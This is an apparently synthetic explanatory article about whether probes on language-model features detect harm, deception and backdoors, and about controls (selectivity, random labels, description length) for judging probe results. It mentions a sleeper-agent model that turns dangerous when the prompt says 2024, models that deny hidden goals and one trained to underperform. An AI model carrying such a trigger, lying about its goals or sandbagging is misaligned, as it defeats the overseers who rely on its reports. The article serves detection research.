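# Do Features Trained to Detect Harm Also Encode Backdoors, Deception and Other Safety Properties?

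## What does it mean for a model's features to encode a safety property?

A neural network converts its input into long lists of numbers, layer by layer, as it computes an output. Those numbers are its features, or its representation of the input. Features learned for one task are often useful for another, so engineers leave the network unchanged and train a small classifier on its features for the new task. In AI safety, the network is usually a language model, and its first task is often to detect whether a text is harmful. The new task may be to detect when a model is lying or whether it has a backdoor, a behaviour planted during training that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger.

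Saying that features "encode" deception or backdoors can mean several things, some of them much stronger claims than others. A good score from the small classifier is much better evidence for some of these claims than for the rest.

### Features and harm classifiers

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers. A stack of layers then updates the vectors. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer adds its result to a running total called the residual stream. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write the vector after a given layer as the sum of the token's starting vector and the outputs of all attention and feed-forward blocks so far. Attention blocks move information between tokens, and feed-forward blocks transform it within a token.

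The vectors are long. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, recorded 3,584 numbers per token in a model with 7 billion parameters and 5,120 in models with 14 and 32 billion. To get one vector for a whole prompt, Tsatsos averaged over its last eight tokens. Taking the last token alone is also common, since attention lets that position draw on everything before it. (The word "feature" has a narrower use as well: Barez and colleagues reserve it for a structure among these numbers that predicts a concept and also affects what the model does. The looser use, in which the features are simply the vector, assumes neither.)

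There are two common ways to turn a language model into a harm classifier. One is to fine-tune the whole model into a guard model. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) started from Meta's general-purpose Llama2-7b and 13,997 prompts and responses. Meta's in-house red team, staff who test systems by attacking them, had labelled each one as safe or as one of six kinds of harm: violence and hate, sexual content, weapons, drugs, self-harm and criminal planning. Fine-tuning used three quarters of the data, for about one pass, and testing used the rest. The model receives a list of forbidden categories and a conversation, then generates the word "safe" or "unsafe", and the probability of that first word is its score. Microsoft Azure's *Llama Guard 3 8B* page describes a later version made the same way from Llama-3.1-8B. None of the six original categories concerns whether a speaker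 is honest or whether a model has a hidden trigger, so the labels don't directly train the features to track either.

The other way is to train a probe, a small classifier that takes a general model's frozen features as input. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) did this at Anthropic in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, using features that a chat model already computes while it answers, so the probe adds negligible computation. In their final system, a linear probe screens all traffic, and a combination of the probe and a separately fine-tuned classifier examines whatever the probe flags. A probe built into a product this way is often called a head, as is any new output layer on a frozen network. The combination resisted attacks better than either part alone, which suggests that the two detect partly different signals.

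Fine-tuning a guard model changes its features, so one can ask how training on harm affected them. A harm probe, however, reads features that come from the model's general training, and only the probe itself is trained to detect harm.

### Linear probes and how to score them

Most safety probes are linear. A linear probe computes

score = w · x + b

where x is the feature vector, w is a vector of weights of the same length, b is a constant, and the dot means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up. The vector w is the probe's direction. As Tsatsos points out, only movement along w changes the score: the features can shift any distance at right angles to it and the probe will give the same answer. With 4,096 numbers per vector, that leaves 4,095 independent directions to which a given probe is blind.

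Two methods of choosing w are standard. The difference of class means needs no training at all:

w = mean(positive) − mean(negative)

One way to get the weights w is to average the features of the harmful examples and subtract the average for the harmless ones. Another is logistic regression, which finds the w and b that make the known labels most probable, usually with a penalty on large weights. Subtracting averages gives weight to every feature whose average differs between the two groups, including features that merely accompany harm in the training set. Logistic regression can give little weight to a feature that adds no information beyond the others.

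Probes are usually measured by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a random positive example gets a higher score than a random negative one. Suppose a detector gives three harmful texts the scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and three harmless texts 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. There are nine ways to pair a harmful text with a harmless one, and the harmful text scores higher in eight of them, so the AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Accuracy depends on the threshold chosen. In this example, a threshold of 0.5 classifies four of the six texts correctly and a threshold of 0.35 classifies five. Bajwa and Poesio (2026) preferred AUROC in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* because no single threshold is comparable between the two kinds of probe. However, AUROC does not measure how many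 false alarms an operator should expect, and where real cases are rare, a probe with a high AUROC can still produce a great many.

The better method of fitting a probe varies by property. Bajwa and Poesio found that, on conversations unlike the training data, their best logistic regression probe detected high-stakes situations with an AUROC of 0.774, against 0.737 for the best difference-of-means probe. For sycophancy, which here means agreeing with a user's false belief, a difference-of-means probe did best, with an AUROC of 0.879.

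### Three senses of "encode"

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) lists four parts of a probing experiment: the original model, the data that trained it, the probe, and a second labelled dataset that trains and tests the probe. The probe's score depends on all four, but researchers have treated it as a property of the model alone, using loosely defined terms such as "quality", "readability" and "extractability".

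In the weakest sense, features encode a property if some classifier, however large, can recover it from them. In information-theoretic terms, the features and the property share information. This definition is easy to satisfy. If a layer's features still preserve most of the text, a second large network could work out from scratch whether the text is harmful or sarcastic. Belinkov notes that a probe can decode a significant amount even from the features of networks with randomised weights. The features can't contain more information about a property of the text than the text does, because the model computed them from it.

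A stronger claim is that a simple classifier, or probe, can recover the property from the features. The probe is normally linear, so the features must already place harmful and harmless texts on different sides of a flat boundary, which the probe only has to find. A linear probe with thousands of weights and a few hundred training examples can still fit many chance patterns, so researchers compare it with the same probe trained on arbitrary labels.

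It is easy to mistake information that a probe can recover for information that is linearly separable. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) reports probes on Llama-3.1-8B with F1 scores (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) of 99%, 83% and 84% on three harm benchmarks. It concludes that "safety-relevant information already lives in LLM hidden states", in linearly separable form. But those probes have 12.6 million parameters, while a linear probe on one of the model's 4,096-number vectors has 4,097. A classifier three thousand times larger can do much more computation of its own, so the scores show that the information can be recovered, but not how simple a probe could recover it.

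The strongest claim is that the model itself uses the property. A successful probe, linear or not, cannot establish this. Barez and colleagues give the example of information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses. Testing for use requires an intervention, such as removing the direction from the features and checking whether the model's behaviour changes. A detector that flags the right cases is useful whether or not the model uses the same information, but anyone who wants to explain or suppress the behaviour needs evidence that the model uses the property.

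### Fixed probes and refitted heads

Suppose a team has a harm probe and wants a deception detector. In fixed-probe transfer, the team applies the harm probe, with the same w and b, to examples labelled honest or deceptive. In refitted-head transfer, it keeps the network frozen but discards the old w and trains a new head on the deception labels. "Transfer" in a report can mean either method, although the two test different things.

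A model's features can encode deception even when a probe trained to detect harm can't detect it. In a toy case with two features, the first, x, is +1 for harmful texts and −1 for harmless ones, and the second, y, is +1 for deceptive texts and −1 for honest ones. Harm and deception are independent, and the four combinations are equally common. The difference of means for harm gives a probe w = (2, 0), which depends only on x. Half of the deceptive texts and half of the honest ones are harmful, so the harm probe is right 50% of the time when used to detect deception. A new head trained on deception labels with the same features learns w = (0, 2), which is orthogonal to the harm probe, and is right every time.

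Harm and deception might agree in 90% of the cases in a dataset, for example if most of the lies come from scammers and most of the honest replies from recipe sites. The same harm probe would then score 90% on deception, even though neither the features nor the probe has changed. On balanced data, its score would fall back to 50%.

The correlation can also make a refitted head's results misleading. If we remove the y feature, the representation contains no information about deception beyond its correlation with harm. A new head trained on the correlated data will still score 90% on that data by using x, so it will look like a passable deception detector.

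| Detector applied to deception | Harm and deception independent | Harm and deception agree in 90% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Harm probe, unchanged | 50% | 90% |
| New head, features include deception | 100% | 100% |
| New head trained on the correlated data, features lack deception | 50% | 90% |

When a fixed probe succeeds, the harm direction ranks deceptive texts above honest ones on that dataset, either because the model represents harm and deception together or because the dataset mixes them. When it fails, deception may still be readable elsewhere in the features. Success with a refitted head on well-balanced data shows that a head of that kind can recover deception, but not that harm training put the information there, since the general-purpose model from which the guard model was made might have worked just as well.

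Comparing directions does not get round the problem. In the correlated dataset, with both features present, the difference of means is (2, 1.6) for harm and (1.6, 2) for deception. The cosine between them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, comes to 0.98. Two properties on perpendicular axes have produced almost the same direction, purely through the choice of examples. (Logistic regression with a light penalty would come much closer to the true axes here, because y alone sorts every deceptive text correctly.)

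A probe can also keep working when its direction no longer closely matches the model's. Tsatsos trained harm probes on four language models and applied them unchanged to models that developers had fine-tuned from those four. In the fine-tuned models, the direction separating unsafe from safe prompts had turned by 17 to 35 degrees. Yet AUROC changed by no more than 0.027 on the prompt set used for training, with related prompts held out for each test. This is less surprising given that a vector turned by 35 degrees keeps 82% of its length along the old direction, a share that reaches zero only at 90 degrees.

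Jiao and Anderson (2026), in *Agent Safety From Within*, found something close to the two-axis picture in real guard models. They studied AI agents that call software tools, and separated two risks: harmful content, which is visible in the text, and unsafe tool use, where an action does not fit the tool or the permission behind it. To test for unsafe tool use, they used pairs of records with identical messages and an identical final action, differing only in the description of the tool the agent called. The guard models' verdicts ranked these pairs no better than chance, but a direction fitted to their internal features ranked up to 94% of the pairs correctly. In general-purpose models the figure reached 98%, so the distinction probably doesn't come from safety training.

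The directions for the two risks were nearly perpendicular in the two general-purpose models compared. Directions fitted to separate halves of the same risk's examples had cosines as high as 0.81 and 0.87, so noisy estimates don't explain this result. In all three guard models, a direction fitted to one risk and applied unchanged to the other risk's pairs ranked them less accurately.

A single new linear probe can give weight to both directions. Jiao and Anderson trained one on features from the general-purpose Qwen3-4B. It averaged 80.7 across six benchmarks in macro-F1 (the F1 score averaged over the safe and unsafe classes), while the best open guard model scored 62.3. When they left each benchmark out of training in turn, the probe averaged 62.6 and the guard 61.1. Much of the probe's advantage therefore depended on having labelled examples from the benchmark it was tested on.

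### Properties of a text and properties of a model

Harmfulness, as defined for guard models, is a property of a text, so anyone with the policy and the transcript can apply the label without knowing who or what wrote the words. Other safety properties depend on the state of a particular model. For example, the "sleeper agent" that Barez and colleagues describe behaves normally when its prompt gives the year as 2023 and follows a hidden, dangerous policy when the year is 2024. A prompt that mentions 2024 is not suspicious in itself and signals danger only for a model with that backdoor.

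The same distinction applies to lying. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) call a falsehood contextual if the transcript exposes it, as when a tool returns one result and the model reports another. They call it introspective if detecting it requires knowing something about the model, such as whether it has the goal it denies having. They took two models fine-tuned to pursue hidden goals and had both deny a goal that only one of them had. With the models' written reasoning removed, the transcripts looked alike, yet a probe on the models' features separated the false denials from the true ones with an AUROC of 0.995.

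A guard model that sees only transcripts cannot distinguish two models whose transcripts are identical. It computes its features from the text, so identical transcripts produce identical features and identical scores. Using a different classification head or training it on more labels would not change this. The monitored model's own features don't have this limit, because they depend on its weights as well as on the text.

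The two models had different fine-tuning, so their features would differ for reasons unrelated to honesty. But the probe was trained on a large collection of mostly contextual falsehoods, not on this pair, so an unrelated difference could explain the result only if it resembled the signs of lying the probe had already learned. Because the probe was a small transformer rather than a linear classifier, the result is evidence that the information is recoverable, but not that it lies along one direction. AUROC was only 0.63 on another of the study's eight models, which was trained to underperform at mathematics. Hollinsworth and colleagues offer evidence that this model may not have "believed" in its hidden goal when questioned, in which case its denials were not lies and the labels were wrong.

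Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that labelling an output as strategic deception requires claims about a model's beliefs and goals that nobody can yet check with confidence. They ask whether a backdoored model is deceiving anyone or only carrying out a conditioned reflex, like an opossum playing dead. A new head learns whatever its labels track, so if the labels confuse reflex with intent, the head may confuse them too.

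Access to a model's features is also less useful than the hidden-goal experiment might suggest. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a paper on tools that describe a model's internal state in words, cites several studies in which this access helped less than hoped when the answer was already clear from the transcript. Some of the best-known results come from such cases. Linear probes on Llama-3.3-70B separated deceptive from honest responses with AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999, but the deception in those datasets was visible in the transcript or in the model's written reasoning. A probe could score high on such data by tracking either the model's state or the text.

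## How can what a probe learned be told apart from what the features contain?

A probe can score highly because the features already hold the information in readable form, or because the probe learned patterns from its own labelled examples. Researchers who studied grammar in language models ran into this problem before safety teams did, and the main controls date from papers published in 2019 and 2020. They usually tested probes on part-of-speech tagging, which means labelling each word as a noun, verb, adjective and so on.

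### What harm training can add

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, treat probing as an attempt to measure mutual information. Write T for the property, R for the features and H for uncertainty in bits. Then

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

is the uncertainty about the property that the features remove. Processing can only lose information, a result known as the data-processing inequality. A model computes its features from the text S, so I(T; S) ≥ I(T; R). For BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, Pimentel and colleagues show that the two sides are equal provided no two sentences produce exactly the same features, because one could then in principle work back from the features to the sentence.

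A probe gives a lower bound on I(T; R), the information the features hold about the property. The bound is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the features, minus the probe's cross-entropy, which is the average of −log₂ p, where p is the probability the probe assigns to the correct label. For an even mix of deceptive and honest texts, the starting uncertainty is 1 bit. If a probe's cross-entropy is 0.4 bits, the features hold at least 0.6 bits of information about deception. A better probe with a cross-entropy of 0.1 bits raises the bound to 0.9 bits. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers should always use the strongest probe they can train. On this view, there is no real difference between a probe extracting a property and learning the task.

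Harm training can make a property of the text easier or harder to read from the features, or discard it, but it can't add information that the text lacks.

How easily a probe can read information from the features still matters a great deal. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) gives the example of intercepted coded messages, which contain a lot of information about an opponent's plans in the information-theoretic sense but tell a reader without the key nothing. The paper therefore measures information relative to a limited family of classifiers. By that measure, computation such as decrypting the messages can create usable information. *Data Checklist* (2024) makes the same point about features, which add no information but can make existing information more usable.

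Suppose a model computes two features, each +1 or −1, and a text is deceptive exactly when the two are equal. These features fully determine whether the text is deceptive, yet a linear probe can classify at most three of the four combinations correctly. If a later layer adds a third feature equal to the product of the first two, a linear probe can classify all four correctly, even though the third feature adds no information. Pimentel and colleagues accept that a language model may make grammar easier to extract in this way, but they found no satisfactory definition of "easy" and left the problem to others.

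The information argument also assumes a perfect probe, one that already has the correct mapping from texts to the property. Real probes have to learn that mapping from examples, and sometimes no number of examples would be enough. One task in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) was to tell true statements from false ones, such as whether Bruce Darnell served in the US Army or the Marine Corps. The sentence determines the correct label, so formally it holds all the information. But a probe can't learn Darnell's service record from labelled statements about other people. If it classifies the sentence correctly, that fact probably came from the model's general training.

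### Control tasks and selectivity

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) tested how much a probe could learn by itself by giving probes a second task with arbitrary answers. They used ELMo, a 2018 language model that gives each word a vector depending on its sentence, and a standard set of 45 part-of-speech tags. For the control task, they assigned each distinct word in the vocabulary a random tag, drawn to match the tags' real frequencies. A word kept its tag in every training and test sentence, so "dog" might always count as a preposition.

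They then trained a fresh probe of the same kind on the random tags and tested it on held-out sentences. Because the tags are random, grammar doesn't help, and the probe has to identify which word a vector came from and memorise that word's tag. It can still score well, because most words in the test sentences also occur in the training sentences. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on this control task.

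| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The linear probe and the large network score almost the same on the real tags, but the network is more than 21 points better at learning meaningless ones. Its extra tenth of a point on the real tags may therefore come from its own capacity. Cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 barely reduced accuracy on the real tags and removed much of the ability to memorise. Dropout, which switches off random units during training and was then the most popular way to limit probes, left the large network's selectivity at 4.1.

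Low selectivity shows that a probe could have got a good score by memorising, but not that it did. On a harder task, predicting which other word in the sentence each word depends on, a network with one hidden layer scored 92.3% on the real answers and 93.0% on random ones. The simplest probe scored 89.0% on the real answers and 82.4% on random ones. Even after Hewitt and Liang tuned their probes for selectivity, a network with two hidden layers was still the most accurate. They infer that the simplest probe cannot extract some of the information about sentence structure in ELMo, so using only linear probes can miss information that the features contain.

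Pimentel and colleagues object that the ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table, so choosing probes for selectivity favours probes that memorise poorly. They see no reason to penalise memorisation, since knowing a language involves memorising many words. The objection is weaker for safety monitoring, because a deception detector that has memorised which words accompany lies in its training set will fail when liars use other words.

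Hewitt and Liang also found that selectivity can reverse a comparison between layers. A linear probe for parts of speech was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer (97.2%) than on its second (96.6%), but its selectivity was lower on the first layer (26.0) than on the second (31.4). They attribute this to the first layer being closer to the raw words, which makes it easier for a probe to identify the word and use that as a clue to its part of speech.

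In this reversal, selectivity rose only because accuracy on the random tags fell by 6.0 points between the layers, while real accuracy fell by 0.6. The probe was the same at both layers, so accuracy on the random tags should not have changed if the control task measured the probe alone. *Probing via Prompting* (Li, Cotterell and Sachan, 2022) tested this assumption directly. It ran the control task on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and again on a copy with randomly reset weights. It used two ordinary probes as well as prompting, in which the frozen model itself produces the label after a learned series of vectors placed before the input.

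| Method | Trained GPT-2, real tags (%) | Trained GPT-2, random tags (%) | Reset GPT-2, real tags (%) | Reset GPT-2, random tags (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 89.6 | 48.8 | 38.8 | 35.8 |
| Small neural network | 94.0 | 69.6 | 47.9 | 45.7 |
| Prompting | 94.3 | 74.5 | 13.1 | 7.7 |

Resetting the weights lowered accuracy on the random tags by 13 points for logistic regression, 24 for the network and 67 for prompting. Accuracy fell because each word has a fixed random tag, and a trained model makes words easier to tell apart. On the trained model, prompting looks the least trustworthy of the three methods because it has the lowest selectivity (accuracy on the real tags minus accuracy on the random ones), at 19.8 points. On the reset model, it looks the most trustworthy because it barely beats the 12.6% that comes from always guessing the most common tag.

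Selectivity is therefore a sound way to compare two probes on the same features. When a team compares a guard model with its base model, a difference in selectivity can come from accuracy on the real labels or on the random ones, so the team needs to report both. Selectivity values are also hard to compare across studies. In *Probing LLMs for Joint Encoding of Linguistic Categories*, Starace, Papakostas and colleagues (2023) measured 96% accuracy on real tags and 63% on random ones for a probe with a hidden layer on the language model RoBERTa. That selectivity of 33 points is higher than the linear probe's on ELMo, but the model, tag set and training length all differed.

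### Description length and information gain

Another way to judge a probe is by how much data or how many weights it needs to reach its score. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, frame this as a communication problem. A sender has the features and the labels, a receiver has only the features, and the sender wants to transmit the labels in as few bits as possible. A good probe shortens the message, because a label to which it gives probability p takes only −log₂ p bits. But the receiver also needs the probe, so the total must include the bits needed to convey it.

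Their online code accounts for the probe's complexity indirectly. The sender transmits a small first block of labels without a probe, using log₂ K bits per label for K possible labels. The sender and receiver then train the same probe on that block, use it to compress the next block, and retrain on everything sent so far, repeating this until the dataset ends. A property that the probe learns from a few examples gives a short code, because labels take fewer bits from early on.

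In a set of 64 texts, half of them deceptive, encoding the first block of 8 labels takes 8 bits. If a probe trained on those 8 gives probability 0.9 to the correct label from then on, each later label takes 0.15 bits and the total is about 17 bits. On another model's features, the probe might predict at chance until it has been trained on 32 labels and only then reach 0.9, which would bring the total to about 37 bits. Both probes end up equally good, so comparing their final accuracy would miss the difference.

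Voita and Titov reran the part-of-speech experiment with a large two-hidden-layer probe. On ELMo's first contextual layer, it scored 97.5% on real tags and 91.9% on random ones. The online code took 96 kilobits for the real tags and 515 for the random ones, compared with about 5,100 to send the tags without any model. On the embedding layer, where each word has the same vector in every sentence, the probe was more accurate on random tags (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%), but the real tags still had the shorter code, at 173 kilobits against 302. Across ten probe designs on that layer, accuracy was higher for the random tags eight times, but their code was never shorter.

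They also tried a code that includes the bits needed to describe the probe's weights, and prunes units that take more bits to describe than they save. On the first contextual layer, the probe's two hidden layers of 1,000 units shrank to 55 and 35 for real tags, but only to 272 and 260 for random ones. Code length also separated a trained ELMo from a copy with random weights above the embeddings more clearly than accuracy did. On a second part-of-speech dataset, the trained model had an accuracy of 97.8% and a code of 192 kilobits, compared with 95.7% and 294 kilobits for the copy.

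Learning curves measure effort in much the same way, and Wu and Wei drew them for safety probes on 20 language models. On the true-or-false task, a probe using all layers of the smallest Qwen2.5 model (0.5 billion parameters) needed about 8,200 labels to get halfway from guessing to its best score, while a probe on the 72-billion-parameter version needed about 240. The best score was also higher on the large model, with an AUROC of 0.94 at a million labels, compared with 0.82 on the small one. Truth seems both easier to learn from a larger model and more fully available in it, which a single score at one training size would not show.

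Pimentel and colleagues proposed a different comparison, information gain over a control function. A control function c strips something out of the features, and the gain is the information lost as a result:

G = I(T; R) − I(T; c(R))

In the experiments, the function c replaced each BERT vector with a fixed vector for the word, so the gain G measured how much information the sentence's context added. English part-of-speech tags have 3.61 bits of uncertainty to begin with. BERT's features reduced this to 0.23 bits and fixed fastText word vectors reduced it to 0.39, so the gain was 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the original uncertainty. For predicting how words depend on one another, the largest gain in any of eleven languages was about 12%.

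The estimated gain for part-of-speech tags was negative in six of the eleven languages, although the true gain cannot be negative. The estimate is unreliable because it subtracts one probe's cross-entropy from another's, and neither probe is perfect. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) explains that the error depends on how far each probe falls short of the best possible one, and is small only when both fall short by similar amounts. A researcher who tunes the probe on the features more carefully than the baseline probe can therefore find a gain that doesn't exist. Belinkov reports that control tasks and control functions are almost equivalent, both in theory and in experiments, so the choice between them matters less than the dispute suggests.

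For safety data, a natural control function keeps a text's words but discards their order and context. The gain over this control then measures what the features provide beyond word counts.

### Random labels for whole texts

Belinkov notes that control tasks suit properties of single words and that it is less clear how to use them for whole sentences. Most safety labels apply to whole prompts or conversations, and each prompt or conversation usually appears in the data only once. A common response is to shuffle the labels across examples. Barez and colleagues likewise describe the control task as random labels on inputs, without requiring every occurrence of a word to share one label.

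The test worked because of that condition. If researchers draw a random label independently for each text, the test labels are unrelated to anything in the training set. On a balanced test, any set of predictions will then be right half the time on average. This holds for both a linear probe and a network with millions of weights, so a score at chance gives no information about the probe's capacity.

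*Knowing Before Answering* (2026) ran a shuffled-label control on 13 models with 90 million to 32 billion parameters, using a three-class task. Average accuracy was 0.332 with shuffled labels and 0.69 to 0.91 with real ones. The paper treats the gap as evidence that the probe was not simply separating arbitrary classes, but any probe on any features would be expected to score about one-third on shuffled labels. The probes in *CG-Probes* (2026), which screen patients' questions, also fell to chance on shuffled labels.

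Shuffling the labels is still a useful check for mistakes in the procedure. If a probe beats chance on held-out examples with random labels, information has leaked between training and test, usually because of how the researcher rescaled or split the data. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026), a paper on detecting whether a model has seen test questions during training, includes shuffling for this purpose.

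Shuffled labels can also reveal capacity if one looks at accuracy on the training examples. A linear probe on 4,096 features has 4,097 adjustable numbers, counting the constant b. To fit n examples exactly it must solve n equations of the form

w · xᵢ + b = yᵢ

with each yᵢ equal to +1 or −1. When n is at most 4,097 and the points are in general position, so that none lies on the flat surface through the others, these equations have a solution for every possible set of labels. In two dimensions the limit is three points. A straight line can split three points in any way one likes, provided they are not in a row, but it cannot separate the opposite corners of a square. The limit is not a cliff, either: with 8,194 examples a linear probe on 4,096 features can still fit half of all possible labellings.

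A safety probe with a few hundred training examples can therefore reach 100% accuracy on them whether or not the features contain the property. A penalty on large weights makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. Wu and Wei's linear probe on a 7-billion-parameter model has 3,584 weights, and several of their training sets have fewer examples than that, the smallest having 32. With training sets this small, only performance on new examples is informative.

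A random-label control for texts needs something that recurs in both the training and test data, as words do in Hewitt and Liang's experiment. Topics and templates are good candidates. A researcher can sort the texts by topic, randomly assign one of the two labels to each topic, train the same kind of probe on those labels, and test it on new texts about the same topics. If a deception probe scores 95% on the real labels and the control probe scores 93% on the random ones, recognising the topic could account for nearly all of the deception probe's success. If the control probe scores 60%, topic is a poor explanation.

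The control needs a fair number of groups and several draws. Suppose a dataset has only four templates, two entirely deceptive and two entirely honest. There are six ways to choose two of the four. One matches the real division and another matches it with the labels swapped, so each draw has a one in three chance of repeating the real task.

In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) built controls of this kind for a different problem. They took the features at each token of a model's written reasoning and copied them into a second run, in which the model had to answer at once. The label recorded whether the second run gave the correct answer. Features from early in the reasoning led to correct answers more often than later ones, so a probe might do well just by detecting a token's position in the text.

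The first control gave all features at the same position one random label, so a probe could learn only by recognising positions. The second shuffled the real labels among features at the same position, which kept each position's true success rate but left nothing else to learn. On Llama 3.1 8B, the probe's AUROC, averaged over 25 reasoning tasks, was 0.836 with the real labels, 0.615 with the random ones and 0.552 with the shuffled ones. On Qwen 2.5 7B, it was 0.796, 0.599 and 0.532. Position explains a little of the result, but most of it must come from something else.

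The second control suits deception data. Suppose half the conversations involve scams, of which 80% are deceptive, and half involve recipes, of which 20% are. A probe that detects only the topic will be right 80% of the time. Shuffling the labels within each topic preserves those rates, so a probe trained on the shuffled labels can still reach about 80%. If a probe trained on the real labels scored 82%, topic could explain nearly all of that score, whereas a score of 95% would need another explanation.

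### What the other controls rule out

Training a probe on random labels tests whether the probe's capacity could explain a high score. If the random labels are assigned by topic, this also tests for one kind of shortcut. Testing other explanations for a high score requires different comparisons.

| Control | Explanation it tests | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Surface-text baseline: a classifier that sees only words or word counts | Wording gives the label away | Patterns of wording too subtle for the baseline |
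| Untrained network: the same probe on a model with random weights | The network's design and the probe are enough without training | Whether general or safety training made the difference |
| Matched-base control: the same head and data on the base model's features | General training had already made the property readable | Whether harm labels or some other part of the fine-tuning mattered |
| Held-out dataset: a test on data from another source | The probe learned quirks of one dataset | Quirks that both datasets share |
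| Choice of layer without test data | One layer did well by luck | All the explanations above |

Studies that use an untrained network as a baseline don't all randomise the same weights. Li and colleagues reset all of GPT-2's weights, and their probe, a small neural network, then scored 48% on identifying parts of speech. Voita and Titov randomised only the weights above ELMo's trained word embeddings, and their probe scored 95.7%. Much of the difference probably comes from the embeddings, because a word's identity largely determines its part of speech. A safety team that uses this baseline should say exactly which weights it randomised.

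An untrained network is also the wrong comparison for claims about the effect of harm training on a guard model, because the guard model could outperform it thanks to what the base model learned from ordinary text. The matched-base control rules out that explanation, but fine-tuning on harm labels also changes a model in ways unrelated to harm, such as fitting it to a particular prompt format. Separating those effects would require a third model, fine-tuned on the same texts with different labels.

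Surface-text baselines matter because, as Wu and Wei note, the wording in many publicly available safety datasets reveals the label. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) used counts of short character sequences for its baseline and left whole types of scenario out of training, so that a probe could not rely on familiar settings. To remove these clues from the data, Wu and Wei built pairs of texts that share as many words as possible but differ in the part that decides the label. In one pair, the harmful request is about which printer makes passable twenty-pound notes, and the harmless one is about stage money. They also tracked words that appeared repeatedly on one side and used them on the other side in later pairs.

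Matched pairs can also directly test what moves a probe's score. In *CG-Probes*, changing only the property of interest moved the score 3.7 times as far as a paraphrase did for one property and 6.2 times as far for another. The score moved in the expected direction in 94% to 99% of cases. This is much better evidence of what the probe learned than the paper's shuffled labels, since a probe that followed wording alone would probably react to paraphrases too.

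A probe's test score can depend as much on how researchers divide the data as on which data they use. Mehrafarin and Konstas kept all tokens from one question in the same part of the split, because neighbouring tokens have very similar features and a probe could otherwise be tested on near-copies of its training examples. They also tested each probe on tasks outside its training data. On Llama, average AUROC fell from 0.84 on new questions from the same task to 0.71 on other tasks of the same type and 0.65 on tasks of different types. Jiao and Anderson's probe for AI agents also scored lower on benchmarks left out of its training.

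Choosing the best layer on the test set inflates scores too. With 100 balanced test examples, a probe that only guesses has an expected accuracy of 50% and a standard deviation of 5 points. The best of 32 independent probes of this kind would average about 60%. Layers of one model resemble one another, so the real inflation is smaller, but a researcher can avoid it by choosing the layer and other settings on separate data. Mehrafarin and Konstas, for example, chose the penalty on each probe's weights using only the training questions.

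Braun's study shows how controls can fail even when a researcher uses several at once. It tested whether a model's features distinguish test questions the model saw in training from similar questions it did not. Braun used random labels to catch leaks, and built the strongest classifier they could from differences in the text of the two sets. That classifier used word embeddings, character sequences, simple statistics such as length, and the probabilities that an unrelated language model gave to the text. Braun also ran the probe on random directions in the features, in case their number alone was enough to separate the sets. The obvious measure was the probe's accuracy minus the text classifier's.

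In simulations with no contamination, this measure should have raised a false alarm about 5% of the time. It did so 3% of the time when the text classifier had 96 inputs and 99% of the time when it had 1,200. With more inputs and the same number of examples, the text classifier fitted its data less well and its accuracy dropped from 65% to 57%, so the probe seemed to detect something that the text didn't reveal. Surface-text baselines for safety probes can be weak for the same reason and make a probe look better than it is, since counts of character sequences can easily add up to thousands of inputs.

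Braun then switched to comparing accuracy across layers, which cancels out the text classifier, and corrected for the pattern that differences in wording alone would produce. In simulations, the false alarm rate returned to roughly its intended level. On real models, the correction was 1.3 to 1.6 times as noisy as the chance variation it was meant to be judged against. Once Braun allowed for that noise, the p-value of the only result that had looked significant rose from 0.0075 to 0.0745. Even models that other researchers had deliberately trained on test questions gave no positive result, so the method has yet to detect contamination outside a simulation.

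## Do safety probes read meaning or wording?

A harm probe might score well because it detects words such as "bomb" and "steal", or the phrasing typical of harmful requests in its training data. Such a probe would be of little use for detecting deception, since most lies contain no alarming words. If it did seem to detect deception, that would most likely be because the deceptive examples happened to be worded like the harmful ones.

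Standard datasets can't show whether a probe responds to meaning or wording. Teams often train probes on AdvBench, a set of blunt harmful instructions, and Alpaca, a set of everyday requests such as tips for staying healthy. The two sets differ in vocabulary, tone and length as well as in harm. Harder tests vary either the wording or the meaning while keeping the other fixed.

### Harmless requests in a harmful form

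In *False Sense of Security*, the best-known criticism of harm probes, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the last token's features from the last layer of seven Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. The probes were more than 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the datasets they were trained on.

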